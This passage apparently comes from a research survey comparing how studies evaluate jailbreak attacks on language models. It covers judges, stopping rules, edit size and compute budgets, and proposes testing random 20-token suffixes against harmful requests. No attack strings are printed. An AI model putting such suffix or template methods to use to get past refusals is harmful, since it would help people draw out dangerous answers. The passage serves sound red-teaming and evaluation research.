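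| Judge | The correct label, or GPT-4o for harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Loss for the ranking, with a separate judge model for harmful answers |
| Stopping rule | First wrong answer or 1,280 tries, for random strings | First answer marked as harmful, or 10 steps | End of the budget, though some methods finish earlier |

The comparison by Ehghaghi and colleagues is weakest in controlling the size of the change, because a template or a free rewriting can alter a request far more than 20 added tokens can. Their curves compare the attacks by computation, but part of the difference comes from what each attack may change. Ben-Tov and Sharif control the edits and the computation most closely, but they use only 15 requests, and more random starts on those requests can't show how the methods would do on others.

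A tester could fill the remaining gap by adding Howe and colleagues' random strings to Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark. With the same computing budget and the same length of 20 tokens, one run could try more than 100,000 random strings. The tester should report the share of requests broken at several points during the run, since the method that breaks more requests early on may not be ahead at the end.
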